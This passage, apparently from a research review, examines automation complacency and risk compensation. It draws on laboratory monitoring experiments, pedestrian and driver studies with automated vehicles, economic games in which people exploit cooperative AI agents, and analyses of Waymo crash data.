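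Parasuraman and colleagues also told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, and they didn't say how bad it was to miss a fault. People in the constant condition could reasonably have concluded that the gauges mattered least. Everyone received the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain the gap between the conditions, but they make it impossible to say which group was checking the right amount.

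The scores on the other tasks are the best reply to Moray. If people in the constant condition had been wisely moving attention from the gauges to steering and fuel, they should have done better at those tasks. They did not do measurably better than the people who caught more failures. Those who caught more failures may have worked harder, though, and avoiding effort is also a reason to check less.

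The replication with 24 participants used an eye tracker to measure how often people checked the gauges. People with the constant, highly reliable program went longer between glances than the other groups, and longer gaps were associated with fewer detected failures (a correlation of −0.57). But the gaps grew only during the first half hour and then shrank toward those of the other groups. If complacency builds up as a machine keeps working reliably, the gaps should have kept growing or at least stayed long. The researchers concluded that the eye-tracking data did not support complacency as the explanation for the missed failures.

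Counting people's glances doesn't show how many they should have made. The sampling model described earlier can estimate that number, but the estimate depends on the assumed penalties. Merritt and colleagues instead asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems in imagined situations. Participants' attitudes to monitoring predicted their answers, but this shows only who intends to check more, not how much checking is enough.

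Experiments can also have the same person watch several systems that differ in reliability. If the systems are otherwise alike, the least reliable one deserves the most attention, however much effort checking takes. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) used this design with 96 people, who watched automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They divided their attention about equally among the displays and caught a similar share of failures on each.

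By this standard, the participants failed to give the unreliable display the extra attention it deserved, perhaps because they hadn't worked out which display was less reliable. They were not too relaxed about the reliable display in particular. They were also about 2.5 times as likely to overlook a problem the automation had missed as to overlook a false alarm. A false alarm draws attention, but a person can find a missed problem only by looking for it.

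### When better automation still helps

Making automation steadier without making it more reliable, as in the 1993 experiment, doesn't prevent any faults, so if people then watch less carefully, more faults are missed. The person and program together did miss more faults in the constant condition. In practice, engineers usually make a system steadier by removing failures, so even if people watch less carefully, there are fewer failures to catch.

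Experiments that vary reliability suggest the gain is often larger. One experiment compared people who had no alarm system with people whose alarms caught between 68.75% and 93.75% of problems. Every group with alarms did better than the group without, and the group with the most reliable alarms did best. People with the least reliable alarms had to pay more attention to benefit from them, and did somewhat worse on another task.

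Gegoff and colleagues likewise found that people made faster and more accurate decisions with the program that was right 90% of the time, even though they were prone to accept its errors. That program gave inaccurate information in 12 of the 120 missions, while the less reliable program did so in 42. The more reliable program would leave more errors undetected only if people missed more than 3.5 times as large a share of its errors.

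These results are averages over many cases, so a more reliable system could still do more harm in a rare, serious failure, when a supervisor who has been relaxing for months must suddenly take over. The last 20 minutes of the 1993 experiment came closest to testing this, and people used to constant automation handled the breakdown worse.

### Automation and risk-taking

Automation could also lead people to take bigger risks. Chen and Zhang (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* with a computer game that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. The player inflates a balloon and earns a small sum for each pump, but loses the money if the balloon bursts before they stop. The main measure is the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst.

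In the first experiment, 55 people either pressed a key for every pump or let the computer pump until they told it to stop. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with the computer, so automation made them more cautious. A second experiment, with 43 people, varied how much control they had over starting the inflation. As the computer took over more of the decision, people generally felt less in control and stopped slightly sooner, though the difference was only about one pump. Chen and Zhang conclude that automation reduces risk-taking by weakening people's sense that they are causing what happens.

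The first result has a simpler explanation. A player who pumps by hand stops by doing nothing, while a player with an automatic pump has to press a key in time. Because the automatic pump adds air every 0.3 seconds, it makes sense to stop it a little early. The players were cautious in any case. If the balloon was equally likely to burst at any point between the 2nd and the 45th pump, they would have earned the most by planning to stop at about the 22nd.

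The third experiment addresses reliability more directly. A warning flashed when the balloon reached roughly half its capacity, but only in 20%, 50% or 80% of trials, and the 51 participants knew which percentage applied. They pumped more when the warning was more reliable, averaging 32.5, 34.6 and 37.4 pumps respectively.

In one respect, this is risk compensation. The number of burst balloons did not change significantly, so people seem to have used the better warnings to earn more rather than to burst fewer balloons, much as the driver in the economics textbook uses a safer car to drive faster. But the extra pumps were not necessarily risky. A warning at the 30th pump means that the balloon will burst between the 55th and the 67th, so a player who understands this can safely pump to the 50th. Without a warning, the 50th pump is a gamble. Part of what Chen and Zhang count as greater risk-taking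 is therefore sensible use of better information.

Automation and reliability can thus have opposite effects on caution. People may be more cautious when they first hand a task to a machine, because they feel less in control, and may later become bolder if it performs well. The balloon experiments can't show this sequence, since each lasted less than half an hour and nobody lost more than a little money.

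### From the laboratory to real work

Unlike most of the crash statistics, these experiments used random assignment, so they are good evidence that a machine's behavior can change, within half an hour, how well people watch it.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a cockpit or control room. Even the more reliable program in the simulated flight failed 12 times an hour. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, or about 120 million times less often. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with systems more than 99% reliable, but they did not test any.

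Frequent failures in these experiments probably make complacency look milder than it would be in real work, because each failure that people notice reminds them to keep watching. Prinzel describes a 1989 experiment in which an aid for air traffic controllers failed twice in two hours. Participants responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second. Someone who has worked with a machine for years without seeing it fail has had no such reminder. Two remedies, returning control to the operator at intervals and planting test failures, are meant to provide one.

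Other features of the laboratory make people look more careless than they would be at work. A student who misses a pointer on a screen harms nobody, and has had minutes rather than years to learn the task. Professionals have training and colleagues, and they can lose their licenses. The 2010 review found complacency among experts too, but researchers can't estimate a pilot's miss rate from a student's.

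Real automation also changes in ways the 10-minute blocks did not imitate. Tan and colleagues study systems whose reliability drops without any signal, so operators must infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work. A supervisor who has correctly learned to trust such a system will keep trusting it for a while after its reliability drops.

AI systems would allow a cleaner test of predictability than the simulated flight did. Researchers could give people two versions of an assistant with the same accuracy, one that always fails on the same recognizable kinds of question and one that fails at random. They could then measure how often people check each version and how many errors they miss. Schuff and colleagues came close to this test by varying how randomly a text classifier behaved, but they measured how well people predicted its outputs, not whether people caught its mistakes.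 People who know which answers to check might miss fewer errors, which would be the opposite of the 1993 result.

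## Experiments and surveys on road users facing automated vehicles

In the laboratory experiments, people watched the automation because that was their task. Pedestrians and drivers who meet an automated car don't have that task, and they can use what they know about the car to their own advantage. Some researchers have tested whether they do by having volunteers encounter vehicles the volunteers knew or believed to be automated. Others have asked people what they would do.

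### Pedestrians against a very slow vehicle

Soni and Fox ran the first test of the Sequential Chicken model with a real automated vehicle. It carried one person and drove at no more than 0.2 meters per second, far below walking pace. To keep the contest even, pedestrians had to place one foot on each floor tile, which made them about 3.5 times slower than usual. Whenever the two were due to reach the crossing point at about the same time, the software randomly chose full or half speed every half second, with probabilities taken from the model. Soni and Fox told pedestrians in writing that the vehicle would change its speed either to let them pass or to try to pass first, as a human driver would.

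Pedestrians won 57% of these contested moments. That figure is a poor measure of how assertive they were, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss. This procedure pushes the result toward an even split regardless of how bold the pedestrians are.

Where pedestrians gave way is more informative. Almost all of them yielded within the last 4 meters before the crossing point. Soni and Fox fitted the model to this pattern and found that pedestrians acted as if a collision were no worse than a three-second wait. The equivalent wait in the vehicle's own software was set to 100 seconds, and Soni and Fox would expect a value in the millions in real traffic.

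The low speed probably explains much of this gap. A car of the same weight at 50 km/h would have nearly 5,000 times as much energy, so pedestrians had little reason to fear an injury. The model also counts a near miss as a collision if both parties are in the same square. The 3 seconds may therefore measure how much people dislike a vehicle coming very close, and they can't be used to predict when someone will step out in front of a car at normal speed.

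The three emergency stops are evidence of risk compensation, because the pedestrians who forced them said they would have been less aggressive without an operator on board who could cut the power. Crash statistics can't show people's reasons. But the evidence comes from only three of 540 crossings, and people who have just forced an emergency stop may prefer to describe it as deliberate. Soni and Fox could not check the explanation by removing the operator, because the law required one.

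Most pedestrians stayed careful at close range. The model predicts that pedestrians will yield about half the time within the last meter, but in the experiment they nearly always yielded. They were willing to contest the crossing while still watching the vehicle, which fits the earlier prediction that people exploit a vehicle before they become careless around it. The experiment had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show whether the vehicle's occasionally not yielding made anyone more careful.

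### Drivers and a car that looked automated

A different Soni led a field test at Delft University of Technology, reported in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022). Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet, straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, where they repeatedly met the same Toyota Prius with the same professional driver. In some runs, the Prius had a fake laser scanner on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver held the bottom of the steering wheel to make his hands less visible. The Prius drove at the same planned speeds with and without this disguise, so any difference in the participants' behavior came from what they believed about the car.

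In each run, the participant first waited at the roadside while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. He lowered a hand at the last moment he would still pull out in front of it. He then followed the Prius for about a kilometer and overtook it when it slowed down.

Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the car when it looked automated. After overtaking it, they also pulled back in with a shorter time headway (the time between a vehicle and the one it follows). But they did not follow the "automated" car more closely than the ordinary one. Half left more room and half left less. Their sideways distance while overtaking didn't change either.

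Soni and colleagues explain this pattern by which driver has to prevent a collision. A driver who pulls out in front of another car relies on that car to brake, while a driver who follows has to keep the distance himself. Participants took less care only where they could rely on the other vehicle to prevent a collision, as the moral hazard model predicts. A human was driving the Prius throughout the test, so the automated capability they relied on did not exist.

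Other evidence on following distance is less consistent. The Delft paper lists small field tests in which drivers followed automated cars more closely. In one, with ten drivers in China, those who believed in the technology left smaller gaps behind automated cars, skeptics left larger ones, and neutral drivers made no distinction. The Delft team's satellite positioning was accurate only to about 4 meters, so it could have missed a small change.

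Before the last three runs with the "automated" car, each participant read a short note about it. The favorable version described the car as risk-averse and good at predicting what others would do, while the unfavorable version warned that it could not always detect its surroundings. The average gap participants required fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds among those who read the favorable note, and from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds among those who read the unfavorable one. Only the first group's gaps shrank significantly between the runs just before and just after the note. The average headway after overtaking was 1.7 seconds without a note and 1.3 seconds after the favorable one.

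This suggests that advertising a car's caution can make other drivers less cautious, but each group had only eight or nine members. The group that read the favorable note required much longer gaps at the start, so its gaps had more room to shrink, and it still required longer gaps than the other group afterwards. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the groups before or after the notes.

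The unfavorable note may have failed because participants could see a person in the driver's seat. They said they felt safe because he could take over. As in the pedestrian experiment, a visible human backup gave people less reason to be careful. But in an earlier experiment that the Delft paper cites, cyclists watching animated videos yielded to automated cars more often after reading negative information.

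These results do not show that the drivers were in danger. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 84 meters in 7.6 seconds, several times its stopping distance. The participants also signaled the smallest gap they would accept but did not pull out. They did overtake, so the shorter headways are better evidence that their driving changed.

### When automation makes people hesitate

Some people become more careful when they meet an automated vehicle. In the crossing experiment *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), participants found the situation harder to understand and hesitated more in front of an automated vehicle than in front of one with a human driver. A display on the outside of the vehicle showing what it was about to do reduced the problem. Instructions on how to read the display made the vehicle's behavior easier to predict.

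*Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from Delft, where Nuñez Velasco and colleagues tested 55 people in virtual reality. Those who recognized a vehicle as automated trusted it more, yet were generally less willing to cross in front of it. The paper also cites a driving simulator experiment in which 42 people merged near convoys of trucks. When drivers could recognize the trucks as automated, they merged more smoothly, and their time to a possible collision was 20% longer.

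These results are consistent with the idea that predictability makes people less careful, because a cautious vehicle can still be hard to predict. The hesitation should fade as people learn how such vehicles behave, or as soon as the vehicle signals what it will do.

### Displays that are wrong

A display that means "I will stop" is meant to make a car predictable at a glance, but pedestrians can look at it instead of the car's speed. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested how far people rely on such a signal. Sixty people crossed a virtual street in a large simulator room in Leeds, where they could walk freely and see their own bodies.

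Each person faced 50 cars, which came around a corner at 48 km/h. In the ordinary trials, a third of the cars did not stop. Of those that did, three quarters signaled that they would stop with a pulsing band of white light. The light came on 18 times in the first 36 trials, and the car stopped each time. In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 meters away, but the car kept going, leaving the pedestrian less than three seconds before it arrived.

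The researchers excluded seven people who had often walked in front of cars that weren't stopping. Of the other 53, 35% were on the road when the car passed, and some had gone far enough to be hit. Others started to cross, noticed that the car wasn't slowing down and moved back. These participants had almost never stepped out when a car without a light failed to stop.

Half of the participants had always seen the light come on one second before the car braked, and the other half had always seen it come on one second after. Both groups made the mistake about equally often the first time, although Kaleefathullah and colleagues had expected the first group to be misled more easily because they had learned to go before the car's movement could confirm the signal. People used to the later light could have noticed that this car, unlike all the others with a light, had not begun to brake.

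Eighteen correct signals are weak grounds for so much trust, because they rule out only failure rates above about 15% (with 95% confidence). The participants also knew from the consent form what the light was supposed to mean, so many probably took its meaning for granted rather than testing it. They might have been more careful on a real street, where a collision would hurt them. In the simulation, seven people kept walking in front of moving cars. But someone who has seen thousands of correct signals may check less than these participants did.

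Participants rated their trust at about 2 out of 10 in the trial where the light first failed. The ratings recovered almost at once, but the failure made people who were used to the early light look at the car again and wait longer before stepping out. When the light failed again in trial 50, nobody in that group was on the road as the car passed, though some in the other group were.

An earlier experiment by Holländer and colleagues, which Kaleefathullah and colleagues summarize, also gave pedestrians wrong signals. Some cars stopped while showing a "halt" symbol, and others kept going while showing a green walking figure. Pedestrians' trust and feeling of safety fell sharply, then recovered as soon as the display worked again. This quick recovery puts pedestrians at risk if the fault returns.

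Even with better software, some signals would mislead pedestrians. A car may correctly signal that it will stop for someone farther down the road, and a nearer pedestrian may think the signal is meant for them. If one signal in 100,000 misled a pedestrian in this way and 35% of those pedestrians stepped out, about one signal in 290,000 would lead someone to step in front of a car that wasn't stopping for them. Displays could still prevent more accidents than they cause by reducing confusion, but the Leeds experiment did not measure that benefit.

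### What people say they would do

Surveys reach many more people than experiments, but they measure intentions. Ye and colleagues summarize an Australian questionnaire from 2022 in which 493 respondents considered risky crossings in front of automated and human-driven vehicles. The respondents trusted the automated vehicles more, saw less risk in crossing in front of them and felt more positive about doing so. This attitude matches what Millard-Ball's crossing game would predict, but it differs from the reluctance that Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found in virtual reality.

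Average results may also not reveal the people most likely to exploit a cautious car. In an American online survey of 482 people, those who reported more traffic violations, lapses and aggressive behavior as pedestrians were more confident about crossing in front of automated vehicles. Deliberate rule breakers were more cautious than others in a later virtual reality experiment with 30 people, but another later study found them less willing to yield to automated vehicles.

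Ye and colleagues surveyed 603 people in China about convoys of self-driving trucks. If pedestrians know that the trucks will stop, they can hold up the whole convoy by stepping out, and heavy trucks that brake suddenly are dangerous. Participants watched a virtual reality video of nine automated trucks passing at 20 km/h, with gaps that grew from 2 to 9 seconds, and pressed a button when they would cross. On average, they chose a gap of 5.35 seconds, and about 10% accepted 3 seconds or less.

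Participants who trusted automated trucks more saw slightly less risk in crossing, and people who saw less risk chose smaller gaps. Trust was linked to smaller gaps only through this perception of risk, and the link was weak: a difference of one standard deviation in trust corresponded to a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations in the gap. Perceived risk had a direct effect about six times as large.

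Even that indirect path is uncertain, because participants rated the risk after choosing a gap. Someone who had just chosen a long gap might have called the crossing risky to justify waiting. The trucks in the video also kept their speed and never reacted to the pedestrian, and the survey included no comparison with human-driven trucks. The survey therefore shows which people accept small gaps, but not whether automation makes them do so.

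### Exploiting cooperative AI in economic games

Economic games can test the motive for exploitation without physical danger. In *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), people played games for money against a human or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less when this served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting the AI.

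The clearest of these games is the Trust game. The first player can end the game immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 points while the first player gets nothing. A second player who takes the 100 points knows that the first player has cooperated, so fear of being cheated can't explain the choice.

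In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people from the earlier US research. They also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time and each earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. The table shows the share of participants who cooperated.

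| Game and country | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game (second player), United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game (second player), Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The Americans were less than half as likely to repay an AI's trust as a human's. In Japan, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people in Japan do not exploit AIs more than humans. That is too strong, because the Japanese results are also compatible with a moderate effect, but the difference between the countries is statistically significant.

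Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 study, argues in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will take advantage of a robot once they realize it will be "cooperative no matter what". She adds that automated cars could cause traffic jams if nobody lets them in. Americans in the game experiments, however, exploited an AI that did not always give in. It cooperated only as often as human players had.

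People also treat AI worse for reasons other than an easy gain. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that players made choices that lowered payoffs more often against an AI than against a human in all five games tested. One was a coordination game, in which players generally do best by matching each other's choices, so exploitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) separated players' motives for defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma by asking what they expected their partner to do. Players cooperated about equally often with humans and AI, but those who defected against an AI were more likely to have expected cooperation than those who defected against a human.

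*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,152 people exchanged messages with a partner before each round of a Prisoner's Dilemma. People cooperated less with an agent designed to be purely cooperative than with other humans. They cooperated as often with a "fair" agent as with humans, though this agent weighed its own interest against the common one and occasionally broke its promises.

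This result suggests that a machine can do worse by being too accommodating, but not that breaking promises helps. The fair agent also reached more agreements to cooperate and sent different messages. Players met a new partner in every round, so they could not learn how a particular agent behaved or punish it. A better test would compare agents that differ only in how often they break promises.

The games are a limited guide to traffic for two other reasons. A player who exploited the AI in the Trust game gained about 60 cents and risked nothing, while a pedestrian risks injury, which may deter people who would happily cheat a machine. Also, cheating an AI in the laboratory harms no other participant, but an automated car may carry passengers who would be delayed. People who feel no guilt toward the car might still feel some toward its passengers.

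### Trust ratings and repeated encounters

How much people say they trust an automated vehicle is a poor predictor of how they behave around it. The Delft drivers reported the same trust in the Prius whether or not it looked automated, but they left smaller gaps when it did. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found more trust but less willingness to cross. Trust may still matter within one person or group, since the Delft drivers who trusted the "automated" car more also tended to accept smaller gaps. But a survey of trust alone can't establish whether people will step out.

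Behavior also changes with practice. In the Leeds simulator, people felt less at risk and stepped out earlier as they gained experience with the light, until the light failed. In Delft, drivers who followed the "automated" car before overtaking pulled back in with shorter headways from one encounter to the next. Drivers who overtook without first slowing down showed no such trend. The notes came before the last encounters, so the test can't fully separate the effect of practice from the effect of information.

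*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar adjustment in a simulated pedestrian trained by trial and error to balance safety against waiting and effort. In traffic that yielded more, the simulated pedestrian crossed more directly and took less evasive action. Weighing time against danger can therefore produce such behavior, but the researchers chose the weights, so the simulation doesn't show how much real pedestrians would adjust.

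The American players in the Trust game took advantage of an AI in a single encounter. On a road, people probably need longer, because they must first find out that the vehicle will stop. The participants in Leeds spent only about an hour in the experiment. Many of them stepped into the road in response to a light during that time, but an hour is too short to show whether someone who hesitates in front of their first driverless car will push in front of one a year later.

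## Observed behavior and crashes around driverless cars on public roads

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, so some people in these cities have had years to learn how the cars behave. If this has made them less careful, drivers should follow the cars and cut in front of them more closely, and pedestrians should step out in front of them more often. If the effect is large, more people should also crash into the cars.

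### Following distance

Automated cars record the traffic around them. Waymo and Lyft, a ride-hailing company that tested its own automated cars, have published some of these recordings. Researchers use the recordings to compare how people follow automated cars with how they follow cars driven by other people.

*Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found conflicting results when it compared 274 cases of a person following a Waymo car with 1,032 of a person following another human driver. Time headways did not differ significantly, but people stopped closer behind the Waymo car in queues, and short times to collision were more common behind it. Readings were dangerous on both of the study's safety measures 0.28% of the time behind the Waymo car and 0.19% of the time behind human drivers. Since the recordings last about 20 seconds each, 0.28% is only about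 15 seconds of driving, which a few incidents could account for.

Other researchers did find a difference in Waymo's recordings. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He fitted a standard car-following model and needed significantly different settings for people behind automated cars than for people behind human-driven ones. Further studies of Waymo data found shorter headways or larger gaps. Both can be true because headway is distance divided by speed. A driver 20 meters behind at 10 meters per second has a headway of 2 seconds, while one 24 meters behind at 15 meters per second has a larger gap but a shorter headway of 1.6 seconds.

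Lyft recorded far more cases with twenty automated cars on fixed routes in Palo Alto, California, between October 2019 and March 2020. *Characterizing Heterogeneous Car-Following Behaviors of Human Drivers in Mixed Traffic* (Sun, Huang and He, 2024) compared 19,754 cases of people following these cars with 22,840 cases of people following human drivers. The minimum time to collision was shorter behind the automated cars, for both aggressive and cautious drivers. Sun and colleagues suggest that this was because people found the automated cars' speed harder to predict and so reacted less to its changes.

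Researchers who found shorter headways behind automated cars have usually concluded that people drive differently behind them. *Beyond behavioural change*, a Delft University of Technology re-analysis of the Lyft data, tested three other explanations by dividing the data into comparable groups and running simulations.

The first possible explanation is that the recordings caught drivers following automated cars and drivers following human-driven cars in different traffic conditions. Suppose everyone keeps a headway of 2.5 seconds in slow traffic and 1.5 seconds in faster traffic. If half of the recordings behind human drivers come from slow traffic, but only 30% of those behind automated cars do, the average headway is 2.0 seconds behind human drivers and 1.8 seconds behind automated cars, even though nobody treats automated cars differently.

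The second explanation is that the speed of automated cars varies by a different amount than that of human-driven cars. A driver following a car that keeps speeding up and slowing down will repeatedly fall back and catch up. Behind a steadier car, that driver can settle at a shorter distance without changing their habits.

The third is that automated cars drive differently, for example in how hard they accelerate. If the car in front pulls away gently, the car behind stays close even though its driver hasn't decided to follow more closely.

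All three explanations accounted for part of the shorter headways. People may also have changed their behavior, but researchers can't tell this from average headways unless they first adjust for how the car in front was driving. The second explanation also makes short headways less worrying, because a steady car is more predictable and a person following it needs less distance to be equally safe.

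### Cutting in

In the Delft field test, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car that looked automated. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for the same behavior in Waymo's recordings. They found 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers.

The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 meters in front of human drivers. The difference remained when the researchers compared only cases at similar speeds. But gaps under 5 meters were less common in front of the Waymo car (9.1%) than in front of human drivers (14.4%). Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they know will yield, or may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably.

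The speed of the cars cutting in is evidence against exploitation, though they also count it as a sign of exploitation. The median car cutting in front of the Waymo was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing. The median car cutting in front of a human driver was 3.8 km/h faster. If cars with these median values kept their speeds, the gap in front of the Waymo would be the larger one after about 2.3 seconds.

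There are two other reasons for doubt. Waymo's cars keep a long distance from the car ahead, which gives other drivers more room to move in front of them. The median lane change in the data lasted 0.6 seconds, but the paper's worked example took 2.5 seconds, so the software may often have captured only part of a maneuver.

The Waymo recordings may be unsuitable for this kind of research. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared them with helicopter video of driverless taxis filmed in and around Phoenix in January 2023. The Waymo recordings contained too few short headways and too little abrupt braking. They are clips of 20 seconds or less from before 2021. Waymo's software also smooths each vehicle's path using earlier and later images, which can remove sudden movements.

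Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cars' software, the streets and the measuring methods also differed, so they can't attribute their results to the processing alone. Smoothing would affect gaps in front of both kinds of car, so it does not obviously explain the 2-meter difference, but it does make the recordings poorly suited to finding rare, dangerous moments. Hu and colleagues used a separate set of Waymo recordings that was not part of this comparison.

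### Crashes per mile

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. The comparison was difficult mainly because companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 incidents involving automated cars from several companies, 159 passed this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

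Waymo reported in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) that its cars had covered about 50 million miles without a driver. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Neither rate includes freeways.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
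|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Another vehicle hit its rear* | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| It hit the rear of another vehicle* | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
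| Any nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

*Crashes between two vehicles only.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The San Francisco comparison may understate Waymo's advantage, because its cars stayed roughly within the city, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. The injury figure somewhat overstates Waymo's advantage, because nearly half of its cars in these crashes were empty.

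Waymo's cars had 64 crashes and would have matched the human rate at about 203, so a few doubtful judgments wouldn't change the overall result. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

The institute's study can't show whether Waymo's cars also prevent deaths. Human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had about one in Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had none, which could easily be luck. Zipper (2026) had questioned the industry's safety claims six months before the study, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The study is independent evidence of fewer crashes, but it doesn't resolve his doubt when it comes to deaths.

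### Rear-end crashes

In 13 of the 15 rear-end crashes between a Waymo and one other vehicle (87%), the other vehicle was behind. For human drivers, the figure is 50%, because every such crash has one driver in front and one behind. Waymo's figure is higher mainly because its cars rarely run into anyone else, so it does not show that people are careless behind them. If Waymo's cars had hit the vehicle ahead as often as human drivers do, they would have done so about 22 times instead of two, and the figure would have been 37%.

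The rate per mile is a better guide. Per mile, other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than human-driven cars, with a confidence interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. The true rates could be equal, but it is unlikely that Waymos are rear-ended much more often.

Waymo's lower rate of rear-end crashes is less certain than the overall result. The researchers judged 308 incidents with driverless Waymo cars too minor to report, and nine more rear-end crashes would have brought Waymo up to the human rate. Waymo's cars also seem to drive more on slow streets than human drivers do. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

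Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these cases, moving in 13, yielding in six, and picking up or dropping off a passenger in four. In the remaining case, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles. One crash killed a motorcyclist, who hit a Waymo from behind as it turned into a parking lot and was thrown in front of another car.

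Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in those seven months, so the rate was at most about 0.48 per million miles. This isn't directly comparable with the institute's 0.26, because the institute counted only crashes between two vehicles and usually left out those in which someone complained of pain and then went home. Waymo had also begun to use freeways. Without a human rate counted in the same way, the 48 crashes can't show whether people drive less carefully behind a Waymo.

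A driver who hits a car stopped at a red light would probably have hit any car waiting there. The six crashes into yielding cars are more relevant, but they don't fit the idea that predictability made people careless, because a driver who has learned that Waymo's cars stop for everyone has a reason to leave more room behind them. The drivers who hit the yielding cars may not have expected them to stop.

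Some of the stops were hard to foresee. One Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. Another started to move, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not allowed on freeways entered one by mistake and stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but the fifth collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. These cars were both cautious and unpredictable, and making them more predictable would probably have reduced the danger.

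To find out whether drivers behind a Waymo are less careful, researchers would have to compare it with human-driven cars that brake as often and as hard on the same streets. A raw crash rate depends on both how often the car in front stops unexpectedly and how attentive the driver behind is.

### Pedestrians and crowds

Researchers do not seem to have published a comparison of how often people step out in front of driverless cars and ordinary cars on the same streets. In the closest early attempt, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) made a car look driverless by hiding the driver in a car seat costume, then observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or traffic circle. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but still managed the encounter. Most were probably meeting such a car for the first time, so the study can't show what people do once they know that it will stop.

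News reports describe people taking advantage of Waymo's cars more openly. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) reports that several men climbed on a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina District shortly before 2 a.m. while a crowd cheered. At one point, three Waymos were stuck there. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an act of vandalism that left a passenger helpless inside the car. One of the 78 crashes also appears to have been deliberate. An SUV driver cut off a Waymo, waited for it to stop and backed into it twice.

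These people relied on the car not to drive at them or push its way out, so they were exploiting it as pedestrians do in the crossing game, but for entertainment or out of hostility rather than to save time. Most of the danger is to the passenger, who can't drive away. However, a handful of news reports isn't enough to calculate a rate, and vandals also attack parked cars, which don't react to them.

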